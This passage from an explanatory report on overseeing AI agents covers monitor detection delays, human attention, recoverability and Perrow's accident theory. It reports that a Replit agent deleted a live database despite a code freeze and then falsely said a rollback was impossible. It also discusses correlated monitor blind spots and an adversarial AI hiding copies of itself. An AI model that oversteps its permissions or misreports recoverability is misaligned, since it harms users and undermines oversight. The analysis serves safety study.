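where Δ is the interval between readings, α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and D is how much each reading reveals about the violation. In their example of a trading agent, α is 0.001, D is 0.2, and the agent's borrowing would reach its limit in 20 seconds. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, the monitor detects the violation in about 3.5 seconds. With a reading every 30 seconds, the formula gives about 17.5 minutes, which is far too late. In their simulations, the delay differed from the formula by about 14%, although it grew with the detection threshold much as predicted.

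### Why more monitors may not help

Averaging several monitors reduces noise, but only the part that differs between them. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two have correlation r, the average of N monitors has an error variance of

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / N).

As N grows, the second term approaches zero and r × σ² remains. With r = 0.3, five monitors reduce the variance to 44% of its original value and a hundred reduce it only to about 31%, whereas a hundred independent monitors would reduce it to 1%. Adding more monitors with that correlation can never reduce the variance further than 1/r, or about 3.3, independent monitors would. Even with unlimited copies of the trading agent's slow monitor, all reading every 30 seconds and sharing this much error, detection would still take more than five minutes.

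Nagaraj and Lee stress that a shared blind spot of this kind slows detection but does not prevent it. It affects only violations that the shared error obscures, and extra monitors still help fully with the rest. In their example, five monitors read the same audit log, so a corrupted log introduces the same error into all five. The remedy is to use monitors that draw on different sources of information. Taking the median reading instead of the average guards against a faulty minority, but it makes the detection delay about 57% longer and fails when most monitors share the fault.

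The delay formula treats the shared error as fresh at each reading, so patience eventually averages it out. A log that is always wrong in the same way would be worse than the formula implies. The other main assumptions are these:

- Risk changes smoothly and linearly, with bell-curve noise. Sudden irreversible harm is a separate event in the model.
- A violation shifts the average push on the agent's risk but not the amount of random variation. If real failures also make an agent more erratic, monitors could detect some that the model counts as unobservable.
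- An adversary picks the violation that is hardest to detect, which is too pessimistic for most accidents.
- The monitors pool all their readings in one place, which is optimistic for a large organisation.
- The interval between readings does not happen to match a rhythm in the system that would hide a change.

Nagaraj and Lee call their description of an agent a "deliberate caricature" and their numbers illustrative. They have not estimated r for any real set of AI monitors.

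In a security simulation by Britain's AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records of GPT-6 Astra's actions that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received the full written reasoning, according to Exame. AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots, but OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning helped a monitor detect problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Repeating the test with another developer's model as the monitor would help show whether using models from the same family caused the decline. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

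## How closely people watch

A warning helps only if somebody sees it. A plant with excellent instruments but an empty control room has high observability and no human attention. At Knight Capital, staff generally did not read the e-mails warning of the fault in their system.

### Measuring attention

Williams and Yampolskiy measure human attention as the number of hours a day an operator spends monitoring or investigating the AI when nothing seems wrong. If nobody monitors it regularly, the analyst records the time between checks instead. Their summary table, however, uses the number of checks per day, which can lead to a very different assessment. A one-hour inspection each morning and sixty one-minute glances spread over the day both total an hour. But a failure that starts just after the morning inspection goes unnoticed for 23 hours, while one that starts between glances may last less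 than half an hour.

The time between checks largely determines the detection lag. If failures start at random moments and every check catches them, the average lag is half the interval. Real checks miss things. If each check has an independent chance p of catching the failure, the average lag is

interval × (1/p − ½).

An hourly check that catches half of all failures takes 90 minutes on average to find one, while a check every two hours that never misses takes 60. Williams and Yampolskiy list both the depth and the frequency of attention as factors that make timely intervention likely, but they leave depth out of their measure.

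The Roomba and HAL-9000 receive the same rating, intermittent attention with weeks between checks. That is reasonable for a robot that could do a few hundred dollars of damage, but alarming for a computer that controls the astronauts' life support. The crew has no routine for inspecting HAL because everyone assumes it is perfectly safe.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself tends to produce this kind of neglect. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where a computer handles normal operation and a person steps in when something goes wrong.

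Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. Designers make mistakes too, and they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough to specify. The operator is left with the other tasks, usually watching the computer and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to do either.

Watching is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source of rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect the events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators log readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

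Competence is also a problem. The firm installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, taking more factors into account. Bainbridge calls monitoring it "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should determine which results to accept.

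Taking over is hard because the operator is out of practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this. And people take over mainly when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

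An automatic controller, like the safeguards in Nagaraj and Lee's model, can mask a growing fault, so the operator has to take over when the problem is at its worst. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at intervening.

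Some of these steps had better evidence than others in 1983. Mackworth had tested the half-hour limit, and other researchers had compared experienced with inexperienced operators. But the concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would lack those skills, was about the future. The "impossible task" is also less general than it sounds, because a passenger who could not have planned the route can still see that the car is about to hit someone.

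### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A trained operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

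| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead, and the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The label changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The software labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
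| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. It had also programmed the car not to brake hard when doing so could soften a collision but not prevent it. The operator was supposed to handle such emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the pause began.

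The failure was visible to anyone watching the road. The streetlights were on, nothing blocked the view, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to avoid the crash. Someone supervising a self-driving car may have had slightly less time. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so even an attentive one might have spent part of those seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake.

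The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

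The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was watching her phone. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed, through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and too little protection against complacency. Several decisions had left the car dependent on one person's attention:

- About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had installed a tablet that made recording events easier, and the change let it put more cars on the road.
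- A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.
- Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In a simulation by Volvo, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

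The pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, according to the NTSB.

The crash supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. The operator was an experienced driver, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience or lack of knowledge as a factor, so loss of skill played no visible role. Nor did her attention fade after half an hour of keeping watch, since the show was already playing when the car left Uber's garage. The more likely link is trust in the system. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times.

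Because of this kind of complacency, a more reliable system can fail less often but do more harm per failure. Suppose a system fails 100 times in 10,000 runs, its operator catches 90% of the failures, and each missed one costs $10,000. The average harm per failure is $1,000, and the total is $100,000. An upgrade then cuts the failures to 10, but the operator relaxes and catches only 40% of them. The average harm per failure rises to $6,000, but the total falls to $60,000, so the upgrade is still worthwhile. If it had cut the failures only to 20, with the operator still catching 40%, the total would have risen to $120,000.

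### How many steps go unreviewed

A driver has to watch continuously, but people who supervise an AI agent usually check its work at intervals, and the agent takes several steps between reviews. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that nobody can monitor every action of a fast or complicated system, and that people often automate a task so that they don't have to monitor it.

If each step has an independent chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

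1 − (1 − h)^T.

Nagaraj and Lee multiply this probability by other terms to get an agent's expected harm. With h = 0.004, or one harmful action in 250, the probability is about 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability because some longer runs contain more than one harmful action, and the formula counts each run only once.

The cost of harm can grow faster than its probability. Suppose the first harmful action starts a loss of $1,000 per step until the next review finds and stops it. This might happen if an agent corrupts a file and then keeps building on it. The table shows the result for 96 steps of work with reviews at different intervals.

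| Steps between reviews | Chance of a harmful action before the review | Expected loss per interval | Expected loss over all 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.7% | $310 | $2,460 |
| 24 | 9.2% | $1,160 | $4,660 |
| 48 | 17.5% | $4,420 | $8,840 |
| 96 | 31.9% | $16,470 | $16,470 |

Lengthening the interval from 12 steps to 24 almost quadruples the expected loss per interval, since a harmful action is about twice as likely and has about twice as long to run. For the same amount of work, the total loss nearly doubles. Going from one review to eight saves about $14,000 here, so the seven extra reviews are worthwhile if each costs less than about $2,000.

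The probability itself can also rise more than proportionally with the number of steps if h is higher in later steps. If h is 0.4% for the first 12 steps and 0.8% for the next 12, perhaps because the agent is working from its earlier mistakes, the chance over all 24 is 13.5%, nearly three times the chance over the first 12.

### Approvals and review load

One way to shorten these unreviewed runs is to make the agent ask permission before it acts. This can prevent even irreversible harm if the person reads the request carefully. But if one request in 250 is harmful, someone who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 99.6% of the time. At 50 requests a day, that person approves a harmful one about once every five working days. They may not learn of the mistake until much later, so their experience on nearly every day suggests that approving is safe.

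Reviewers may also lack the time to read every request properly. Two minutes on each of 250 requests adds up to more than eight hours. If a firm gives its staff more agents without more time for review, reviewers have to spend less time on each request, let requests pile up, or approve some without reading them.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) draws on research from medicine, journalism, defence and other fields to describe problems with how people oversee AI. One is automation bias, in which people accept a system's recommendations without enough checking, often because the output is fluent and confident. Another is alert fatigue, in which hospital staff who receive too many redundant warnings become less responsive to important ones. Supervising several agents adds to the workload, since one agent's output often becomes another's input, and an error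 can spread before anyone traces it.

More explanation is not an easy remedy. Ahmed and colleagues report that detailed explanations can overload busy clinicians and push them towards mental shortcuts, which makes misplaced trust more likely. They offer their account of how the problems reinforce one another as an untested basis for future empirical work. The hospital research mostly concerns people who receive advice or warnings, so it applies to agents' permission requests only by analogy.

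Pressure can make people more or less likely to accept a computer's decisions. Ahmed and colleagues say that users who must decide quickly may accept an AI's decision without exercising meaningful control. But Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let a computer assign most of the work when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She also describes a 1980 study by A. R. Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work. A busy reviewer may therefore approve everything or redo everything, depending partly on how far they trust the system. A firm that measures only how often its staff reject requests would have trouble telling whether they approve the rest out of careful trust or habit.

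Heavy reliance on AI may also erode the skills needed to review its work. Ahmed and colleagues warn that professionals who lean on automated recommendations can lose the judgement that comes from experience, and then struggle to evaluate a situation independently or step in when the system fails. Bainbridge had a similar fear about the second generation of plant operators. A programmer who has only ever approved an agent's code, without years of writing software by hand, may not know what a subtle mistake looks like.

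### Making limited attention go further

None of this makes human attention useless. People can't watch everything all the time, but they can often choose what to look at.

Sampling works well against failures that recur. If a supervisor checks a random 10% of an agent's actions, a single harmful action has a 10% chance of being checked. If the same fault occurs 30 times, the chance of checking at least one instance is about 96%. The supervisor also has to recognise the fault, which is harder if it shows only in the overall pattern, as with the biased benefits program.

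The Tempe crash suggests how much sampling can achieve. If the operator looked down as often on earlier trips as on her last one, ten random checks on her driving would have had about a 98% chance of catching her looking down at least once. A single downward glance proves little, but several would have been a good reason to watch the recording. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's own checks identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, and the company retrained nine and dismissed nine. Those checks usually followed a report, so they are little evidence of how common phone use was. The NTSB thought regular reviews could have uncovered such violations and helped operators stay attentive, though it had no comparison to show how much they would have helped.

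Ranking actions by risk works well when failures are rare but serious. Suppose a reviewer has 125 minutes for 250 requests. Spending thirty seconds on each might catch 30% of the harmful ones. The reviewer could instead spend five minutes on each of the 25 riskiest requests and let the rest through. If those 25 include 80% of the harmful requests and a five-minute review catches 90% of them, the reviewer catches 72% overall. With these catch rates, ranking is better as long as the top 25 contain more than a third of the harmful requests. This argument rests mostly on arithmetic and common sense, and the result depends on how good the ranking is. A request to delete a database is easy to recognise as risky, but a small change to a shared setting may look routine.

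Uber's software shows how a bad ranking can waste an operator's attention. The car could alert its operator, but it did so only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first identified the emergency, would have come too late for her to stop. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver had to be braking hard about two seconds before impact.

The evidence on training is more mixed. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The studies she cites found that simple pictures of a control panel were enough to teach people to recognise some faults, but that faults that appear as changes over time required a moving simulation. Practising with known faults did not prepare people for unknown ones, so she advised teaching general problem-solving strategies. She drew these arguments mostly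 from related experiments, not from trials of a complete training programme.

Training also improves people's ability to respond more than their willingness to watch. Uber's operators took a course of at least three weeks that included practice on a closed track with motorised dummies, some simulating jaywalking pedestrians. The operator in Tempe had completed the course and practised for almost exactly the emergency she faced, but she was looking at her phone when it happened.

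When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and fitted a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. Two hours is four times the limit in Mackworth's experiments, although driving in traffic offers more to look at than his displays. The NTSB said the second operator and the real-time monitoring began to address the gaps in oversight. Uber made these changes together, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and at first tested only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so its later record could not show how much the extra attention contributed.

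## Stopping a failure and undoing its effects

Once someone notices a failure, any further harm depends on what they can do about it. Williams and Yampolskiy call this correctability and rate it from 0 (operators cannot correct the failure) to 5 (correcting it is trivial). The score is high if operators can switch off the AI without disrupting the rest of the system, or if a backup can quickly take over. It is low if the system cannot run without the AI and nothing can replace it.

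### Three abilities in one score

Correcting a failure can involve halting the AI, carrying on without it, and reversing what it did. A system may allow one of these but not the others.

| System | Halting the AI | Carrying on without it | Reversing what it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba that swallowed a ring | Easy | Easy, with a broom | Easy until someone throws away the dust bag |
| HAL-9000 | Very difficult | Possible, since people or ordinary software could run the ship | Impossible for the astronauts it killed |
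| Microsoft's chatbot Tay | Easy | Easy, since nothing depended on it | Impossible once people had read the tweets |
| AI controlling a chemical plant | Easy | Possible only if staff or another controller can run the reaction | Possible only until the reaction runs away |

Williams and Yampolskiy's scores do not treat the abilities to stop a failure and undo its effects consistently. They give Tay a 2, although they write that switching it off had no practical downside, which by their own definition should mean a high score. The 2 makes sense only if it also reflects the tweets that people had already read. They give the Roomba a 5 because its owner can replace it or clean by hand. Yet they mention in a footnote that a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. They give HAL a 0 largely because it is hard to switch off, even though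 the crew had other ways to run the ship.

Stopping the AI may also leave its last action in effect. If a plant operator switches off a controller that has opened a valve too far, the valve stays open. Some machines therefore need a safe state. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an AI-controlled helicopter that switches to a simple hovering program when it flies too low or too fast. Cutting the power would also stop the AI, but the helicopter would crash.

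Williams and Yampolskiy recommend maintaining a non-AI backup for systems that have low correctability and cannot go offline. Such a backup is less likely to share the AI's faults, but it needs staff who still have the skills to run it, and it must be switched on. Uber's test car in Tempe came with Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it. A backup can keep the service running, but reversing the AI's mistakes takes other preparations, such as keeping the e-mails that a faulty filter has discarded and letting users search them.

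### Recoverability

Nagaraj and Lee combine detection and repair into one number, recoverability, which is the share of harm that people can avert or reverse:

recoverability = P(detected in time) × P(repaired, given detection)

If operators detect 90% of failures in time and can repair half of those, recoverability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and 55% of the harm remains. Out of 100 equally harmful failures, they miss 10, detect 45 that they cannot repair, and repair the other 45. Repairs are often partial, so 0.5 could also mean that a typical repair undoes half the damage.

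Improving the weaker of the two factors usually helps more. Raising the chance of detection from 0.9 to 1.0 would increase recoverability only from 0.45 to 0.50, while raising the chance of repair from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase it to 0.54. A firm in this position should probably improve its backups before it buys another monitor.

Recoverability can also drop when people need it most. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a capable attacker suppresses logs and interferes with repairs. In their simulation, they assume recoverability is 0.85 in ordinary episodes and 0.25 during an attack, so the share of harm that remains rises from 15% to 75%. A firm that measured recoverability only in routine failures would overestimate how much harm it could undo after an attack.

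The detection lag also affects the chance that backups can repair the damage. Suppose a firm copies its customer records every night and keeps the last seven copies. If an agent deletes the records and someone notices at once, the firm loses at most a day's work. If the agent instead corrupts a few records a day and nobody notices for ten days, even the oldest copy contains about three days of errors, which staff have to find and correct by hand. Restoring the records also does not recall letters or payments the firm sent because of the errors.

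### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a browser-based service for building software, deleted a company's live database. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs, and he initially believed the data were gone for good. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). A code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, was also in force.

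In posts on X on 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He then reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says that he recovered the data manually, which may simply mean that he started the rollback himself. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

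Replit's quick-start guide had the correct answer. As The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out, the guide states that a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and covers database changes. A rollback also discards everything done since that checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the agent's conversation context, so anyone who wants to investigate a failure should save a copy of the conversation first.

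The false answer also appeared in Analytics India Magazine, which reported that the deletion could not be reversed and that the AI's own logs confirmed this.

A repair only helps if someone tries it. Suppose a rollback succeeds 95% of the time, but users who have been wrongly told it is impossible try it only half the time. The chance of repair is then 47.5%. Vanlightly, an engineer who wrote about the case, considers it lucky that Lemkin went against the agent's advice. An agent that has just failed is an unreliable source on whether the damage can be undone, so users should check the documentation or ask the provider before giving up.

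Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that in a post on 20 July he promised a refund and an investigation, and said the service had backups that users could restore with one click. Replit also began to separate development and production databases, so that an agent working on an unfinished app could not reach live data. Other changes included a planning mode in which the agent cannot alter code, and a requirement that agents consult Replit's internal documentation. The separation should prevent similar deletions, and the documentation may help agents answer correctly if one still happens. This account rests mostly on posts by the customer and the chief executive, who both had a stake in how the story was told.

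### Automated repair

Lemkin had to find out for himself that he could recover the data. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested whether an agent can detect and repair its own failures. Their system runs inside the agent's normal cycle of planning and acting, and follows rules that people write in plain language. Each rule has three parts:

- a trigger, which names the tool whose use activates the rule
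- a check, which describes the failure, such as a sensitive file copied to an unprotected folder
- a remedy, such as deleting the copy and confirming that no other sensitive files are exposed

After each step, the agent checks any rules the step triggered. If it finds a failure, it carries out the remedy and ends the original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans.

The researchers tried this on three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. The researchers gave the agents risky tasks from existing test collections, wrote the rules for those risks by hand, and judged by hand whether a failure had occurred and whether the repair had worked. They excluded tasks that the agent refused or could not complete. The totals below add up the results for each category of risk.

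| Agent | Failures | Detected | Repaired | Repaired, as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 | 22% |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 | 94% |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 | 91% |

The code agent repaired every failure that the researchers considered repairable, but these came from only 7 of the 25 categories. The researchers classed the other 18 as irreversible and did not score repairs for them. Some clearly are irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online, but others look fixable. For example, a programmer could correct a badly chosen random seed before anyone relies on the program. The 22% therefore probably understates what is possible. Even so, a high success rate among repairable failures is weak evidence of overall recoverability when most failures fall outside that group.

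The checks and repairs took seconds. The code agent took about 10 seconds on average to run a task, the check added another 7, and the repair took 10 or 11. That is fast enough to clean up a misplaced file, but someone could copy a file posted online before it is removed. The system raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks. Safe tasks took about 40% longer with the checks in place.

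These results probably overstate how well the system works, because the researchers tested it on the same kinds of danger they had written the rules for. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to about 85% for the code agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some of GPT-5's remedies were unrealistic, such as "restore deleted file" where no copy existed. The agent that causes a failure also judges whether one has occurred and carries out the repair, so a misunderstanding could affect all three. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing doubtful cases to a person. That would not have helped with an answer like the one Lemkin received if the agent had been confident in it.

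### Does only prevention work against irreversible harm?

Xiao and colleagues relied on new rules to prevent a repeat of the failures they classed as irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that detection and reversal cannot work against irreversible harm, however many resources go into them. They consider three controls: reviewing the agent's actions, making their effects reversible, and preventing some actions, for example by withholding a permission.

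Their theorem concerns the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes, where an episode is one session of the agent's work. Suppose catastrophes occur in a share p of episodes, with p below 1%, and each costs at least θ. Catastrophes then make up at least p/0.01 of the worst 1%, so

average loss in the worst 1% ≥ θ × p / 0.01.

In their example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, which gives a loss of at least about $29,500, compared with the firm's limit of $2,500. The simulated loss is higher still, at about $148,000, because most of the catastrophes cost well over $50,000.

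Review and reversal do not appear in the formula because Nagaraj and Lee assume that neither affects a catastrophic action. It follows almost immediately that no amount of either can bring the loss within the limit. The theorem is still useful as a quick test of a design because an analyst can apply it without simulating every combination of controls. But it cannot show that review has no effect on catastrophic actions, because that is one of its assumptions.

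Their first simulation instead assumes that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action blocks it 90% of the time. It covers 500,000 episodes of 12 steps each, in which the catastrophic action is a large, irreversible transfer of money. Enough review brings the catastrophe rate below the limit of one per 1,000 episodes, while better reversal does not change it.

Review still fails to prevent some catastrophes, partly because reviewers cannot check everything when many actions need attention at once. With review alone, the rate never fell below about 6.6 catastrophes per 10,000 episodes, or about 660 a year at a million sessions a year. The average loss in the worst 1% also stayed above $2,500, so the firm in the example would need prevention even if review worked as well as it did in this simulation.

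Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that review that blocks a share q of catastrophic actions multiplies the minimum loss by (1 − q) and can partly replace prevention. Applying the same factor to the simulated loss of $148,000 gives $14,800 when q is 0.9, still about six times the limit. Review would have to block at least 98.3% of catastrophic actions to meet the limit, even if the agent caused no other losses. In their calculations, the cheapest acceptable combination of controls uses prevention to remove about 99% of the catastrophic risk.

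Whether a reviewer or a missing permission stops a transfer matters a great deal in practice, although it makes no difference in this arithmetic. A reviewer would have to maintain that 98.3% while reading mostly harmless requests, and people tend to start approving such requests without reading them. An agent without permission to make transfers is blocked as reliably on the ten-thousandth attempt as on the first, provided the permission system has no flaws that the agent or an attacker can exploit.

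### Approval before, detection after

The theorem's assumption is reasonable for someone who inspects transfers after they have gone out. It is wrong for someone who must approve each transfer first. Suppose the same person, looking at the same information, recognises a harmful action nine times out of ten. The benefit depends on when they look:

- If they look before the action, they avert 90% of the harm, since nothing has happened yet that needs repair.
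- If they look afterwards and can repair half of what they find, they avert 45%.
- If they look afterwards and the harm is irreversible, they avert nothing.

Earlier detection can still limit the harm from a series of irreversible actions. A clerk who notices the first of ten fraudulent transfers cannot recover that money but may stop the other nine.

In their advice to designers, Nagaraj and Lee treat prevention as including a separate channel, outside the agent, that irreversible actions must go through and that has its own authorisation. Most people would call a person's approval of transfers in such a channel review. The claim that only prevention works is therefore much narrower than it sounds, because it rules out relying on detection and repair after the fact but allows approval in advance.

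However, the approval has to be enforced. Lemkin's agent deleted the database despite a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" them, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Nothing stopped the agent from acting without approval. Enforcing approval would have meant withholding write access to the database until Lemkin approved the change.

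Whether an action is irreversible also depends partly on the system around it. Nagaraj and Lee give destructive actions on production infrastructure as an example of irreversible harm. The Replit agent took such an action, but a rollback reversed it because Replit had kept earlier versions. A bank can likewise make a payment reversible for a day by waiting that long to send it. Other harms are harder to make reversible. For example, a backup can't restore privacy after a stranger has copied medical records.

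### When shutting down the AI does harm

Halting an AI can itself cause damage if too much depends on it. Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework covers the extreme case of catastrophic loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It includes a response plan only for the costly cases. For the impossible ones, it recommends advance measures to keep control recoverable, such as equipping every large power station with a physical shutdown switch that no cyberattack can bypass.

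The response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes the automatic circuit-breakers mentioned earlier. People should be able to reset them quickly, and a circuit-breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected.

An adversarial AI may wait for people to relax, so Gruetzemacher proposes responding to one with increasingly severe measures. Each measure requires authorisation from more senior officials than the last and stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Containing the AI is only the first stage, because it might, for example, have hidden copies of itself on consumer devices, ready to restart once the networks come back.

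Three classes of response match the severity of the incident:

| Class | Accident | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restriction of critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action |
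| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns coordinated across countries | Shutdown of power and production |

Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic. Cutting off power could affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water.

The framework also sorts incidents by entrenchment, meaning how deeply AI is embedded in critical infrastructure. A rogue program confined to one data centre is a Class 0 problem if the developer can shut the building down. If hospitals, food distributors and power grids all run on the same system, shutting it down stops them too. Gruetzemacher argues that a response is justified only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would cause. Entrenchment raises that threshold, so people may reasonably tolerate a dangerous system for longer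 if they cannot do without it.

Suppose shutting down a system would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 10%. If backup systems cut the cost of the shutdown to $2 billion, the threshold falls to 2%, and officials can act on much weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher similarly argues for strengthening food supplies, medical supply chains and power networks in advance, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the country can survive it.

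Gruetzemacher reports no tests of the proposed framework in drills, simulations or real incidents. It leaves out how to detect and verify a loss of control. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear and that the need for international coordination gets too little attention. The framework also does not explain how officials would tell an accident from an adversary during an incident. If they mistook an adversarial AI for an accident, they might reset the circuit-breakers and give it a second chance.

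## Coupling and complexity within a system

Some failures do most of their harm by causing other failures, and how far they spread depends on how the system's parts are connected. Charles Perrow based normal accident theory on those connections, developing it after the Three Mile Island accident and publishing it in 1984. He classified systems by whether their interactions are linear or complex and whether their coupling is loose or tight.

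### Perrow's grid

In a linear system, parts affect one another in an order that operators expect and can follow. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's later encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives the example of an assembly line, where a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a complex system such as a chemical plant, waste heat from one stage may be used to warm another, so a fault in one place can show up as an odd temperature somewhere else. Complex systems also tend to have feedback loops, instruments that show the state of the process only indirectly, and shared components whose failure disables several functions at once.

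A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps must happen without delay and in a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. Spare staff, supplies and backups exist only where designers provided them. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, rearrange the work or improvise a substitute.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
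| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening but cannot isolate the failure from the rest of the dam. A university has many unexpected interactions but also a lot of slack. It can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision, and students can take many courses in a different order.

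Perrow's argument about complex, tightly coupled systems such as nuclear plants starts from the fact that equipment, designs, procedures and operators all fail occasionally, so designers add safeguards. In a complex system, two or more small failures can combine in a way that nobody anticipated, which defeats the safeguards and baffles the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone works out what is wrong.

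Designers cannot check every combination of parts in advance. If a system has 100 parts in a line and each affects only the next, there are 99 links to examine. If any part can affect any other, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A new safeguard is another part, so it also adds combinations to check.

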